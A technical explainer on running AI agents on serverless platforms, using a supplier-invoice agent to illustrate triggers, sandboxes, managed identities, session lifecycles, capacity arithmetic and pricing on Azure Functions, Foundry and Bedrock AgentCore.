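# Serverless runtimes for AI agents: triggers, sandboxes, permissions and the risks of unattended runs

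## What a serverless agent is and what happens in one run

A serverless agent is a program that runs on a serverless platform and uses a language model to decide what to do. The platform is a cloud service that starts computing capacity when work arrives, bills by use and leaves the customer no server to manage. The model repeatedly chooses the next action and receives its result. An email, a timer or a message in a queue can start the agent, which may then read documents, run code, query databases and send replies with no person present.

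Consider a company that receives invoices from many suppliers by email. An agent that handles them goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What changes outside the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | A supplier's email arrives and starts the agent | Nothing |
| 2. Reading | The model receives the text of the email and the invoice | Nothing |
| 3. Code | The agent runs Python on the attachment to extract the line items and check the total | Nothing, provided the code stays inside its environment |
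| 4. Lookup | The agent fetches the matching purchase order | Nothing |
| 5. Draft payment | The agent files a payment that a person must still release | A new record in the accounting system |
| 6. Reply | The agent writes back to the supplier | A message that the company cannot reliably take back |

### Functions, triggers and the agent loop

A serverless function is code that a platform runs in response to an event. The developer supplies the code and declares a trigger, the rule that determines when it runs, such as when a message arrives or at a set time. When the trigger fires, the platform reserves an environment (an isolated process, container or virtual machine) and runs the function there. If no events come for a while, the platform can shut down every environment, which is called scaling to zero. The next event then has to wait for a new environment to get ready, a delay called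 a cold start.

In an ordinary function, the developer fixes the order of operations in advance. An agent runs a loop instead. The program sends the model instructions, the data from the event and a list of tools, which are operations the program can perform at the model's request. The list gives each tool's name, description and arguments. The model returns either a tool request or a final answer. If it returns a request, the program performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A step is one model call, together with the resulting tool calls and the program's work around them. A run is everything from the trigger event until the agent finishes or somebody stops it.

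The model keeps no memory between calls, so in the basic form of this loop the program sends the whole conversation every time. Suppose the instructions and tool list take *b* tokens (word fragments used to measure text) and each step adds *r* more. Over *n* calls, the model reads *nb* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. If *b* is 2,000 and *r* is 1,000, six calls use 27,000 tokens and twelve use 90,000. The cost of a run therefore grows faster than the number of calls, even before adding the cost of the tools.

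Many useful tools belong to third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents discover and call tools on other servers. A connector is a ready-made, authorised link to an outside service such as Outlook or Salesforce, and it can start an agent or give it tools. Since no person is logged in, the agent acts under a workload identity, which is an account that belongs to a program. Azure calls this a managed identity, and AWS calls it an execution role. A session keeps conversation history, files and variables under one identifier so that several calls or runs can share them.

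### Where agents fit functions, and where they do not

Supplier invoices arrive unevenly, perhaps three on a quiet day and two hundred at the end of the month. A platform that adds environments for the burst and removes them afterwards suits that pattern. Functions also come with triggers, identities, logs and network controls, so an agent developer does not have to assemble these.

Cold starts are a fairly small objection to serverless agents. InfoQ's *Azure Functions Ships Serverless Agents Runtime at Build 2026* quotes Microsoft's Azure Functions team as saying that its agent runtime adds no cold start beyond that of a regular web-triggered function: "The infra is not the bottleneck, the LLM is." The team gave no measurements, but the claim is plausible for the invoice agent, which makes about six model calls in a row and has nobody waiting at a screen.

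Waiting is a harder problem because functions follow what Microsoft (2026) calls an "execute-and-return model", in which the code starts, does its work and ends. An agent that asks a supplier for a missing document on Monday and gets it on Thursday cannot stay in memory while it waits. It also cannot rely on anything it left in memory, because the platform may send the next event to a fresh environment. The agent must therefore save anything it will need later in storage outside the function's environment.

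The third difficulty is that an agent chooses its path at run time, as it loops, partly based on text that a stranger wrote. The developer of an ordinary function knows which systems it will touch, and can grant access to only those, test the paths and estimate how long each will take. An agent's developer has to grant in advance whatever access any legitimate run might need, and can give only a range for duration and cost.

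Durable execution handles much of the waiting and state problems. The platform records each completed step, so an interrupted run resumes from there instead of starting over. Microsoft's *durable functions* page gives the example of an insurance request in which several documents need inspection in parallel, a missing one needs a second look after a delay, and a review packet depends on all the checks. In the normal tool loop, every result goes back to the model before anything else can happen, and the application has to keep the job alive throughout. Microsoft's alternative, Dynamic Workflows, has the model write a structured plan once. The runtime validates the plan, restricts it to tools the developer has allowed for this purpose, and runs it without sending intermediate results back to the model. These tools must be idempotent (running one several times has the same effect as running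 it once), because a failure can make one run again.

Microsoft compared the two approaches on one structured task with a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. The workflow version used 56% fewer tokens when the input covered one service and 93% fewer when it covered ten, and produced the same final reports. Microsoft's *Azure SDK Blog* reports that total time also fell by 77 to 95%. These are the vendor's own figures for a task that suits the method, but their direction matches the arithmetic above, since the plain loop rereads more when there are more intermediate results. The workflow version is less flexible because the model writes the plan before seeing the results. If the third document contains something unexpected, the run can adapt only if the plan already allowed for a surprise or handed that part to another agent.

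### The Azure runtime and its files

The Azure Functions serverless agents runtime is an example of how the parts fit together in a product. *Introducing the Azure Functions serverless agents runtime (preview)* (Chu, 2026) announced its public preview on 2 June 2026. Microsoft has since renamed it "hosted skills", the name used in its October 2026 posts. The new name is slightly confusing because, in the same runtime, "skill" also means a reusable file of instructions that an agent can load when it needs one.

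The runtime probably remains in preview after Microsoft's Ignite conference, scheduled for 17 to 20 November 2026. Microsoft's *azure functions* page lists the general availability of managed connectors, for both hosted skills and ordinary function apps, among the Ignite announcements. Microsoft's event summary marks those connectors, Go and .NET 11 as generally available, but lists hosted skills without that mark. Microsoft warns that features, configuration names and supported connectors can change before general availability, so it is worth checking the current documentation before planning production use.

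A project for this runtime is a Python function app with some extra files. It must contain `function_app.py`, which holds a couple of lines that hand control to the runtime, two ordinary configuration files (`host.json` and `requirements.txt`) and at least one agent file, whose name ends in `.agent.md`. The invoice agent's file could look like this:

```
---
name: Supplier Invoice Agent
description: Checks supplier invoices and drafts payments.
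model: $FOUNDRY_MODEL
timeout: 600
trigger:
  type: queue_trigger
  args:
    queue_name: supplier-mail
    connection: AzureWebJobsStorage
---

You handle invoices that suppliers send by email.
Each queue message identifies one email.

1. Read the email and the attached invoice.
2. Run Python on the attachment to extract the
   line items and check the total.
3. Look up the purchase order.
4. If the amounts agree, file a draft payment.
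   Never release a payment.
5. Reply to the supplier with the invoice status.
```

The block between the dashed lines, called front matter, configures the agent, and the text below it becomes the model's instructions. In this version, a short ordinary function watches the mailbox through a connector and writes one queue message per email, although a connector trigger could also start the agent directly. Each file allows only one trigger, so an agent that should also run every night needs a second file.

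`$FOUNDRY_MODEL` is a placeholder that the runtime replaces with a setting from the app's configuration. If the setting does not exist, the runtime leaves the placeholder unchanged, so a misspelt name in the instructions reaches the model as literal text. This mistake is easy to miss when nobody reads the prompt.

The instruction "Never release a payment" is also only text for the model. The agent cannot release a payment because it has no tool or permission to do so.

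The other files are optional, and the invoice agent would use most of them:

- `agents.config.yaml` sets defaults for the whole app, such as the model, the time limit (900 seconds if the developer chooses nothing) and the address of the service that runs generated code. Values in an agent's own file take precedence.
- `mcp.json` lists remote MCP servers. The tools for reading and sending Outlook mail would come from here. The runtime accepts only servers that it can reach over HTTP, so a tool server that runs as a local process will not work.
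- `tools/` contains the developer's own Python functions, here one for the purchase order lookup and one for the draft payment. The preview registers only the first supported tool in each Python file, so each needs a file of its own.
- `skills/` contains the reusable instructions mentioned above, for instance a checklist for credit notes. The runtime loads their names and descriptions first, and the model can ask for the full text.

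The developer has to write tool descriptions carefully. The model relies on names, descriptions and argument types to choose a tool and fill in the arguments, so a vague description of the lookup function can produce a wrong lookup even if the function's code is correct.

### What happens at start-up

Configuration takes effect before any invoice arrives. When the Azure Functions host, the part of the platform that manages triggers and calls the developer's code, loads the app, the runtime goes through eight operations:

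1. It finds the app's root folder.
2. It loads `agents.config.yaml`.
3. It loads every agent file.
4. It looks for MCP servers, skills and custom tools.
5. It combines the app-wide defaults with each agent's own settings.
6. It validates the result.
7. It assembles the final set of tools and skills for each agent. An agent receives everything the runtime has found unless its file excludes something.
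8. It registers the triggers, along with any optional chat or MCP endpoints.

From then on the host treats the invoice agent like any other function with a queue trigger. The sequence contains no model call. Validation can catch a malformed setting, but ambiguous instructions, or a particular supplier's layout that the model will misread, show up only in a run.

### What happens when the trigger fires

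When a supplier's email arrives, a message enters the queue. The host picks up the message, after a cold start if no environment is ready. The runtime then builds the agent from its instructions, model setting, tools, skills and any session history. It passes the agent to Microsoft Agent Framework, the company's library for agent programs, which runs the loop.

On the first call, the model receives the instructions, the queue message and the tool list, and returns a request for the email. The function app sends this request to the Outlook tools under its managed identity, which has no mailbox. In Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a person opens the connection once in the portal and signs in with a Microsoft 365 account. The managed identity can then call the connector's MCP server, which uses the connection that the person authorised. Every message the agent sends therefore relies on both the managed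 identity, which allows the program to make the call, and the account of whoever signed in, perhaps months earlier.

Once the invoice is in the conversation, the model writes Python code for the program to run. The program sends the code to a sandbox in a separate Azure service. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. Files and variables there can persist between tool calls in the same agent session. If the run has no session identifier, the runtime uses a fresh sandbox, so that one supplier's attachment is not still there when the agent processes the next supplier's invoice.

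In the next calls, the model requests the lookup, the draft payment and the reply, and the program carries out each one. The loop ends when the model returns text without a tool call. If a web request had started the run, this text would go back to the caller. A queue message has no caller, so the text is useful only if the agent also writes or sends its result somewhere. In Microsoft's quickstart, an agent that runs on a timer without email delivery leaves its answer in the function's logs. The accounting department will not look there, so the draft payment and the reply are the only output it sees.

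The runtime keeps session history in the function app's own storage account, but this history is different from a business record of what the agent has already handled. *Building Event-Driven Agents with Azure Functions*, on baeke.info, describes a sample agent that posts a daily news digest to Teams and saves the identifiers of posted articles in a separate file. The instructions ask the model for distinct articles and a single call to the posting tool, but the tool's code removes the repeats. An invoice agent needs a similar record of handled invoices and a check in code, because a line in the prompt against paying twice would be a much weaker safeguard.

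### Two other ways to host the same work

The Azure runtime places an agent inside a function, whereas a managed agent runtime reserves an environment for each session and keeps the agent's files and state available across several exchanges. In Microsoft's version, Foundry hosted agents, the developer supplies a container with the agent's code, and the service manages its endpoint, identity, sessions and scaling. In June, Microsoft (2026) described sandboxed sessions with state and file access, and expected general availability by early July. This design suits the supplier correspondence better if it goes back and forth for days and the agent needs the earlier files for each reply. It is more work for the developer, who has to build and maintain the agent program. A post on baeke.info describes it as overkill for the news digest.

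The simplest design is an ordinary function that calls a model at one or two points. Code fetches the attachment, the model extracts the supplier, order number and total, and code does the rest in a fixed order. Microsoft moved towards this pattern too with Agent bindings, a preview feature from October 2026. They add "bounded AI reasoning" to a Python function app while ordinary code stays in control.

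This last option is a strong alternative to an agent for the invoice example, whose six stages are known in advance. A function that always performs them in the same order is easier to test and needs fewer permissions. An agent works better when the cases vary, such as when an invoice covers two purchase orders, a supplier sends a credit note, or a scan is missing a page. A company whose suppliers nearly all use one standard form probably does not need an agent here.

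### What "unattended" changes

No one reviews the invoice agent's actions before they take effect. The model outputs a tool call, the program executes it, and a person learns of it afterwards, if at all. By contrast, people who use a chat assistant usually read its answer before acting on it, and many coding assistants prompt the user for approval before running a command.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can change. Several of Microsoft's examples are agents that mostly read and report. Chu's announcement suggests one that prepares a morning briefing and another that investigates incidents in system logs. InfoQ reports that the Functions team runs an agent on a timer to check the security settings of its GitHub repositories and report what it finds. A mistake in such a report can mislead readers, but they still decide what to do. Other agents, including the invoice agent,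 make changes themselves. Chu also proposes some that look up a customer, send an email and update a database record in a single run.

The steps in the invoice run carry different risks. A wrong lookup does no harm until something acts on it. A person has to release the draft payment, so the company can catch a mistake there as long as that person compares the draft with the invoice. Nobody checks the reply before it is sent. If the model misreads the total and confirms the wrong amount, the supplier has that confirmation in writing before anyone at the company has opened the invoice.

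## Choosing a platform by run length, waiting time, capacity and price

The invoice agent makes about six model calls per run, and its program has almost nothing to do while it waits for each answer. The platform still has to keep the run's memory and files during the wait. Platforms differ in what they charge for that time, whether they reserve a whole environment for the waiting run, and how many environments one customer may hold. These differences will barely matter to a company with two hundred invoices at the end of the month, but they may rule out some platforms for a service with thousands of runs in progress.

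### How much of a run is waiting

*Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) examined 3,549 steps from 384 agent sessions. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with LangGraph and Strands, two libraries that run the agent loop. They worked on retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a public benchmark with a simulated customer. Of the sessions, 256 ran on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, AWS's managed runtime for agents, and the other 128 ran in a self-hosted container.

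The median wait for the model was 2.74 seconds per step with LangGraph and 2.59 seconds with Strands. Nine waits in ten fell between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Each extra token in the model's answer added about 19 milliseconds. Extra input added no measurable time between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, so a growing conversation does not make the agent wait longer for each reply at these lengths. Input and output probably differ because a model server reads the whole input in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time.

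The computing time is an estimate. In a live agent, a timer around the model call measures both the wait for the model and the time the program spends packing the conversation into a request and unpacking the reply, which is probably most of the computation. Sreenivasa therefore ran a separate benchmark with the real client software and a simulated network, taking an agent through 40 steps with scripted replies in each run. Processor time rose linearly with request size. For LangGraph inside AgentCore, it was about 1.35 milliseconds plus 0.22 milliseconds per kilobyte.

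Sreenivasa combined this with the overhead recorded in the live agents to get a low and a high estimate. The high estimate includes a correction because, in a test on a desktop computer, a step used more processor time after seconds of idleness than straight after another step. The estimates range from 4.5 to 23.4 milliseconds per step for LangGraph and from 4.5 to 38.9 for Strands.

Let *w* be the wait and *c* the computing time in one step. An environment that serves a single session is busy for a fraction *c*/(*w* + *c*) of the time. For each processor core's worth of actual work, the platform must therefore hold this many environments:

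(*w* + *c*)/*c*

One core can handle about 610 sessions at once when *w* = 2,740 and *c* = 4.5 milliseconds, and about 68 when *w* = 2,590 and *c* = 38.9 milliseconds. So 1,000 sessions in progress keep between 1.6 and 15 cores busy.

As a check, Sreenivasa ran up to 400 sessions at once on the desktop, with a faked network and delays drawn from the real waits. Scaled up to 1,000 sessions, the results give 3.8 to 9.3 busy cores, which is within the calculated range. The number of environments per busy core should fall in longer conversations, because computing time grows with the request and the wait does not. Sreenivasa's extrapolation to 50,000 tokens gives 26 to 47, but that length is far beyond those in the data.

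The benchmark carried out these agents' tool calls itself, so the measured steps include neither the wait for a tool nor the processor time the tool uses. The invoice agent's steps would include both. A slow purchase order lookup would make the idle share even larger, while running Python on a long attachment in the agent's own environment would make it smaller. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, in its sections on browser and code execution tools, puts waiting at 30 to 70% of the time for agent workloads, compared with more than 98% in Sreenivasa's data. The two figures probably describe different work, so a team should measure its own agent before relying on either.

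### What platforms charge, reserve and limit

Sreenivasa also compared the public documentation of nine platforms as of 27 October 2026. The table covers the ones most relevant here. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An isolate is a lightweight sandbox that shares a process with others. An idle timeout is how long a platform keeps an unused session's environment before reclaiming it.

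| Platform | Charge during a model call | Reserved during a model call | Default limit | Capacity of one environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Runtime (AWS) | Memory, no CPU | A microVM | 5,000 active sessions in two US regions, 2,500 elsewhere | One session |
| Foundry hosted agents (Microsoft) | CPU and memory of active sessions | A sandbox | 1,000 to 2,000 sessions per region | One session |
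| Vertex AI Agent Engine (Google) | Allocated CPU and memory | An instance, possibly shared | 1,000 instances at most | Nine requests, or one if the code is synchronous |
| Lambda functions (AWS) | Memory for the elapsed time | An environment | 1,000 requests at once per region | One request |
| Lambda durable functions (AWS) | The step, as usual | An environment, released only for timers and callbacks | 1,000 requests at once | One request |
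| Lambda MicroVMs (AWS) | Compute while running, storage while suspended | A microVM | 400 GB of memory per region | One session |
| Cloud Run (Google) | The instance, while any request is in progress | A shared instance | 100 instances per region | 80 requests, adjustable to 1,000 |
| Cloudflare Workers | CPU time only | A shared isolate | No general limit | Many requests |

AgentCore doesn't charge for the processor while an agent waits, but it still reserves the microVM. Sreenivasa's data support the documentation on this, since every step in all 256 AgentCore sessions ran in the same process, even after pauses of up to ten seconds. Customers therefore still have to fit every waiting session under a quota, which is a bigger problem than the charge for an idle processor.

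Suspending an idle environment has a similar limitation. Lambda can suspend a microVM after a period without traffic, and AWS then charges only for storage. But the suspended microVM still counts towards the 400 GB memory limit, and Lambda never suspends one during a request, which is when the agent waits for the model. Durable functions free their slot while waiting for a timer or an outside reply, but by Sreenivasa's reading of the documentation, they keep it during a model call inside a step.

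Only general-purpose platforms share an environment between requests by default. In 2025 and 2026, AWS added two such platforms, Lambda web functions and Lambda Managed Instances. AWS's and Microsoft's agent runtimes keep sessions separate because an agent may run code that a model has just written. An instance of Google's agent runtime handles several requests only if the developer has written the agent asynchronously, so that one request can proceed while another waits.

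Microsoft's *Introducing the new hosted agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) calls it unsafe for sessions to share a container. But a Microsoft guide to serving several users from one session, quoted by Sreenivasa, warns that "one session per user doesn't scale". Both points are reasonable, and a team has to decide whether safety or scale matters more for its agent.

The survey is one author's reading of pages that change often, and the paper is still partly a draft. For example, its reference for the Cloudflare limits includes a reminder to verify the address. The AgentCore entries match AWS's pages, but the other entries are worth rechecking before a team relies on them.

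### Run length and the life of a session

An AgentCore session begins when a program calls the runtime with a new session identifier. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the runtime reserves a microVM for that session and sends later calls with the same identifier to it. The session is active while it handles a request or a background job, and idle otherwise. It stops when it has been idle for 15 minutes, its microVM reaches the maximum lifetime of eight hours, a health check fails, or the client calls `StopRuntimeSession`.

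A later call can restart a stopped session under the same identifier, but the new microVM starts without the old one's memory and files unless the developer has configured persistent storage. If a supplier sends a document days late, the agent can therefore process it in the same session, but it won't have its earlier working files without that storage.

The runtime detects ordinary requests automatically, but the agent's code has to report background jobs when the platform runs a health check. Otherwise, the agent would look idle, and the platform could stop a job halfway.

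AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* allows idle timeouts as short as 60 seconds. Each new call resets the idle timer but not the lifetime timer, which runs from the creation of the microVM. The same page recommends starting with the default idle timeout of 15 minutes. That is sensible for a chat where a person may return after a pause, but longer than necessary for an agent that handles one email and finishes.

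How long a single piece of work can last also depends on how the program calls the runtime. The limits in AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* are as follows, together with the limit for the newer Instances option:

| Way of running on AgentCore | Longest duration |
|---|---|
| Synchronous request, in which the caller waits for the answer | 15 minutes |
| Streaming connection | 60 minutes |
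| Background job in a microVM | 8 hours |
| Session on Instances | 14 days |

AWS added the Instances option to AgentCore in August 2026, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The option runs agents in the customer's own account on Amazon EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. AWS still starts, patches and removes the machines. According to AWS's *Instances*, each session runs on a separate EC2 machine, where several agents can share files and graphics processors. After 14 days, AgentCore terminates the machine but keeps its storage volumes, so a later call can continue with the same files on a new machine.

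A developer cannot switch between microVMs and Instances after creating a runtime, so the choice deserves some thought at the start. The first call of a session is slower on Instances because AWS has to set up a machine first. Instances make little sense for processing invoices that take half a minute each. They fit work such as converting a large code base, where one agent writes code and another tests it for hours in the same folder.

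Sreenivasa's comparison does not include run length. A team that leans towards one of the other platforms should check that platform's time limit early, because longer runs cannot finish there.

### Closing sessions and sharing environments

Sreenivasa simulated a busy service to compare the effects of different hosting rules. Sessions arrive at random, about 30 per second, and last 33 seconds on average, which keeps about 1,000 in progress. The number of steps in each session and the length of each wait come from the live agents. Computing time per step is fixed at one of several estimates between 4.5 and 38.9 milliseconds.

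| Hosting rule in the simulation | Average environments held |
|---|---|
| One per session, left to a 15-minute idle timeout | 28,432 |
| One per session, closed when the conversation ends | 1,008 |
| Up to 64 sessions in each | 17 |
| Up to 256 sessions in each | 5 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 28, which can be worked out without a simulation. A session that works for 33 seconds and then sits idle for 900 holds its environment for 933 seconds, about 28 times as long as the work took. Forgetting to close a session therefore has the largest proportional effect on short event-driven runs. For a session that does ten minutes of work, the same timeout raises the total from 600 to 1,500 seconds, a factor of only 2.5.

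Sharing an environment between 64 sessions reduces the number of environments by a factor of 59 compared with closing each one promptly, but the sessions compete somewhat for the processor. With two virtual processors per environment and the highest estimate of computing time, the slowest 1% of steps waited at least 40 milliseconds for the processor, which nobody would notice on top of a 2.7-second model call. With 256 sessions per environment and the same estimate, the steps needed more processor time than the environment had, and they queued for seconds.

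These savings assume that it is acceptable for sessions to share a process. Sessions that do so also share memory, and a crash while reading one supplier's attachment could end 63 other runs. The simulation leaves out these risks. It also gives each isolated session a full processor, which may make isolation look slightly better than it is, and assumes that nobody pauses to think between steps, which is realistic for an unattended agent but not for a chat.

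The study as a whole is also limited to one benchmark, one family of models and conversations of up to 10,000 tokens. It counts the environments that a customer holds, which can be far more than the provider pays for, because a provider can run many idle microVMs on one physical machine. Sreenivasa works for AWS, which sells two of the platforms in the study, but did the research independently on a personal account and has published the data and code. The main finding is unfavorable to AWS. Even a large error in the computing time would not change that finding, because it depends on the difference between seconds and milliseconds.

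### How many environments the invoice agent needs

The average number of environments in use equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each run holds one (Little's law, a basic result about queues). Suppose a service handles invoices for many companies and receives two supplier emails a second, on a runtime that dedicates an environment to each session. Suppose each run takes 33 seconds, the average in Sreenivasa's data.

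- If the program closes every session at the end, the service holds 2 × 33 = 66 environments.
- If it leaves them to the 15-minute timeout, it holds 2 × 933 = 1,866.
- If it leaves them to a 60-second timeout, it holds 2 × 93 = 186.

Sixty-six environments fit under every default limit in the table above. AgentCore could also hold 1,866 sessions, but they would use 37% of the quota in its two largest regions and 75% elsewhere, before counting other agents in the same account. On Foundry, they would exceed the limit in a region that allows 1,000 sessions and nearly fill one that allows 2,000. Until recently, they would also have exceeded AgentCore's default quotas, which Renascence's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore quotas rise 5x* gives as 1,000 in the two largest regions and 500 elsewhere.

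The service should therefore close its sessions explicitly. On AgentCore, the program that passes the email to the agent can call `StopRuntimeSession` once it has the result. The program could crash before making that call, so a short idle timeout is also useful. By the third calculation, a 60-second timeout would keep the number of open sessions under 200 even if every close failed.

AWS also limits how fast an account can create sessions, by default to 25 a second. Sreenivasa calculates that 5,000 concurrent sessions of 33 seconds each would allow about 150 new conversations a second, but at the default creation rate only 25 × 33 = 825 sessions would be in progress at once. The quota of 5,000 becomes the tighter limit only when a session holds its environment for more than 200 seconds (5,000 ÷ 25). AWS can raise both limits on request.

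These figures are all averages. If emails arrive independently, the number of simultaneous runs averages 66 with a standard deviation of about 8, so the service would rarely need more than 90 environments at once. But invoices come in bunches, because many companies send them on the last working day of the month, so the peak hour is a much better basis for planning than the monthly average.

Even then, the small company from the earlier example would have little trouble, so it can choose a platform based on other factors. If all 200 of its month-end emails arrived in the same second, AgentCore would take eight seconds to start the sessions, which would occupy at most 200 places.

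A larger service also needs to track sessions in progress against the quota, which gives a much earlier warning than processor use. Together, 1,000 sessions in progress use the equivalent of 15 cores at most, so a chart of processor use will look almost empty when the platform starts refusing new sessions.

### What the compute costs

Sreenivasa calculates that compute for an agent like this one costs a few per cent as much as the model tokens on platforms that charge for elapsed time, and less on those that don't charge for an idle processor. Price is therefore a weak reason to prefer one serverless platform to another, although a few pricing rules can surprise a team.

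AgentCore microVMs have two platform versions with different rates. Version 1, the default, costs $0.0895 per hour for each virtual processor (vCPU) and $0.00945 per hour for each gigabyte of memory. This example assumes that an invoice run takes 33 seconds and uses half a gigabyte. The memory for 100,000 runs costs about $4.30 if the program closes each session when the run ends, and about $122 if each session stays open for 933 seconds. Processor time adds less than a dollar for all 100,000 runs, even at a high estimate of nine 40-millisecond steps per run, though AWS also bills some system overhead.

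Version 2 costs more per unit, at $0.1276 per vCPU-hour and $0.0169 per gigabyte-hour. It starts agents from a prepared snapshot and, according to AWS's *microVMs*, reclaims memory as the agent releases it. AWS reclaims idle memory after 120 seconds, which helps long sessions with pauses but not a 33-second run. Version 1 is therefore probably cheaper for the invoice agent, which would need version 2 only for its more consistent start-up.

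Memory tends to make up most of the bill because AWS charges for it until the session ends. In AWS's example, a customer support agent has ten-minute sessions and spends 90% of the time waiting. Each session costs $0.0067 at version 2 rates, and memory accounts for 68% of that.

In November 2026, AWS added an option to commit to a baseline of processor and memory for each session at a lower rate. The customer pays for this baseline until the session ends, whether or not the agent uses it. For processor time, the option saves money only if the agent uses more than about 78% of its baseline (the committed rate of $0.0997 divided by the standard rate of $0.1276). Processor time would cost much more under this option for an agent that computes only 1% of the time. The option also lets a session grow temporarily to 8 vCPUs and 32 GB of memory, four times the earlier maximum, which could be worth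 the price for an agent that occasionally processes a very large file.

For Instances, AWS charges the normal EC2 price for as long as the machine runs, plus a 12% management fee. AWS's example, a machine with eight vCPUs and 16 GB of memory, costs about $0.32 an hour with the fee. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* cites an estimate from the firm eCorpIT that Instances become cheaper than microVMs at about 24% sustained processor use.

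That threshold depends on how much memory the microVMs use and which version they are. AWS's published rates give the same 24% for this machine if the alternative is version 1 microVMs that use all 16 GB the whole time. At version 2 rates, the threshold drops to about 5%. If the agents need much less memory, microVMs stay cheaper up to a higher level of use. An agent that mostly waits for a model is below all of these thresholds, provided it doesn't hold much memory while it waits. Several agents sharing one machine may keep it busy enough to make it the cheaper option.

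### The Azure Functions runtime

Sreenivasa's comparison does not include the Azure runtime from the previous section. Foundry hosted agents are limited to one session per sandbox, but this limit does not apply to the Azure runtime. The invoice agent runs there as an ordinary queue-triggered function, so its loop scales by the rules of the function app.

Its capacity depends on how many queue messages one environment processes at once and how many environments the hosting plan allows. The service with two emails a second needs the same 66 environments as before if each processes one message at a time, but five if each processes 16. A team should look up both numbers for its plan in the Azure Functions documentation and test them with a burst of sample messages, because the runtime is in preview.

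The separate sandbox service for the Python code needs its own capacity check. Sixteen agent loops that share one function environment may still hold sixteen sandboxes, so the sandbox service's session limit and idle timeout could become the main constraint. Here too, multiplying arrival rate by holding time estimates how many sandboxes are in use at once.

### Choosing in practice

Run length comes first because it can rule out a platform completely. The need for isolation narrows the choice further, and the next check is whether the remaining platforms can handle the traffic.

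1. **Find the longest run, including any wait for a person or a supplier.** If the agent has to wait for hours or days, it should save its state and end the run, or use a durable function that releases its place. For continuous work of up to 15 minutes, an AgentCore request is enough. Work of up to eight hours can run there as a background job. Anything longer, or anything that needs a graphics processor, points to Instances or an ordinary server.
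2. **Decide what has to stay separate.** If the agent runs model-written code in the same environment as its loop, each session should have an environment of its own, which means AgentCore microVMs, Foundry hosted agents or Lambda MicroVMs. If the agent only calls tools that the developer wrote, or sends generated code to a separate sandbox, its loop can run on a shared platform such as Cloud Run.
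3. **Multiply the peak arrival rate by the holding time.** The result has to fit under the session quota with room for the account's other agents, and the arrival rate has to fit under any limit on new sessions. If it does not fit, the team should first make sure that it closes sessions, then shorten the idle timeout, and only then ask for a higher quota or move to a shared platform.
4. **Compare prices among the platforms that are left.** The holding time and the memory per run matter most here, and a day of real traffic will give better values for both than a benchmark can.

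Almost any of these platforms will do for the small company. If it already uses Microsoft 365 and accepts a preview product, the Azure Functions runtime is a natural choice because it includes the connectors and the separate sandbox. The choice is harder for the service that receives two emails a second. It could run the loop on Cloud Run, where 66 simultaneous runs would fit within one instance's default limit of 80, and send the Python code to a separate sandbox. The loop would then need few environments, but the team would have to build the sessions and connect the sandbox itself. AgentCore would handle more of that work, but it would use a microVM for every run, and the team would have to be strict about closing them.

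## Setting the trigger and making repeated runs harmless

The trigger determines who can start the invoice agent, how many runs can happen at once, and whether one email can lead to two payments. An agent in the Azure runtime can use the ordinary Azure Functions triggers or a connector event, and most other serverless platforms offer close equivalents.

| Trigger | Who can cause a run | What the platform checks | Where to filter | If events outpace runs |
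|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP request | Anyone who can reach the address and pass its check | A key or a signed-in identity, or nothing on an anonymous endpoint | A schema for the request body | Callers wait, time out or get an error |
| Timer | The schedule alone | Nothing, as there is no caller | The query that collects the work | Runs overlap or start late |
| Queue message | Any program that may write to the queue | That program's identity or key | The program that writes the messages | Messages wait in the queue |
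| Storage or database change | Anyone who may write to the watched folder or table | Permission to write there | The path or table, then code | A bulk import can start thousands of runs |
| Connector event, such as new mail | Anyone who can send to the mailbox | The connection's sign-in, not the sender's | The trigger's settings, then code | A queue behind the connector can absorb the burst |

### Who can start a run

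An HTTP trigger needs the most care because its address is usually public. Azure Functions can require callers to send a key or, through its built-in authentication, to sign in with Microsoft Entra ID or another identity provider. It can also accept calls with neither. *Azure Functions Ignite 2025 Update* (paulyuk, 2025) gives a sample configuration for a weather service that accepts anonymous calls. That is harmless for a weather service, but the same setting on an agent that sends email would let anyone who found the address start runs.

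Callers can also reach an agent without using its trigger. According to Microsoft, setting `builtin_endpoints: true` in the agent file adds a debugging chat page, a chat API and an MCP endpoint. A queue-triggered agent in production rarely needs any of them.

The platform checks the program that delivers an event, but someone else may have written the event's content. In the invoice example, only the function that watches the mailbox should have permission to write to the `supplier-mail` queue. Anyone who knows the invoice address can still cause a run by emailing it, so the queue's messages may point to text written by a stranger. Sender addresses are easy to fake, so a match with the supplier list is a useful filter but weak proof of identity. Hostile text can also manipulate the agent once a run starts, which is a separate problem.

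Ordinary code should do the filtering before the model runs. The mailbox function can drop newsletters, automatic replies and messages without an attachment before it writes to the queue. An instruction such as "ignore newsletters" would require a model call for every newsletter and would sometimes fail. For HTTP triggers, the `input_schema` field makes the runtime validate the request body. Filters also make mistakes, so rejected emails should go to a folder that a person checks now and then. Otherwise, an invoice sent from a supplier's new address could go unpaid for weeks.

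### When events arrive faster than runs finish

A program that calls an agent over HTTP may time out before the run ends and send the same request again. An endpoint that queues the request and returns a receipt at once is safer.

A queue holds the extra invoices until a run can start. If the company allows four runs at a time and each takes 33 seconds, 200 month-end invoices take 200 × 33 ÷ 4 = 1,650 seconds, or about 28 minutes, which is acceptable for draft payments.

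Azure's two queue services have different defaults. The Storage queue column below comes from Microsoft's documentation for that trigger, and the Service Bus column comes from *How to Troubleshoot Azure Functions Service Bus Trigger Issues* (vikasgupta5, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog. An agent's trigger registers as an ordinary function trigger, so the same defaults presumably apply to agents.

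| Default | Storage queue | Service Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Messages processed at once | 24 per virtual machine | 16 per instance, multiplied by the number of cores |
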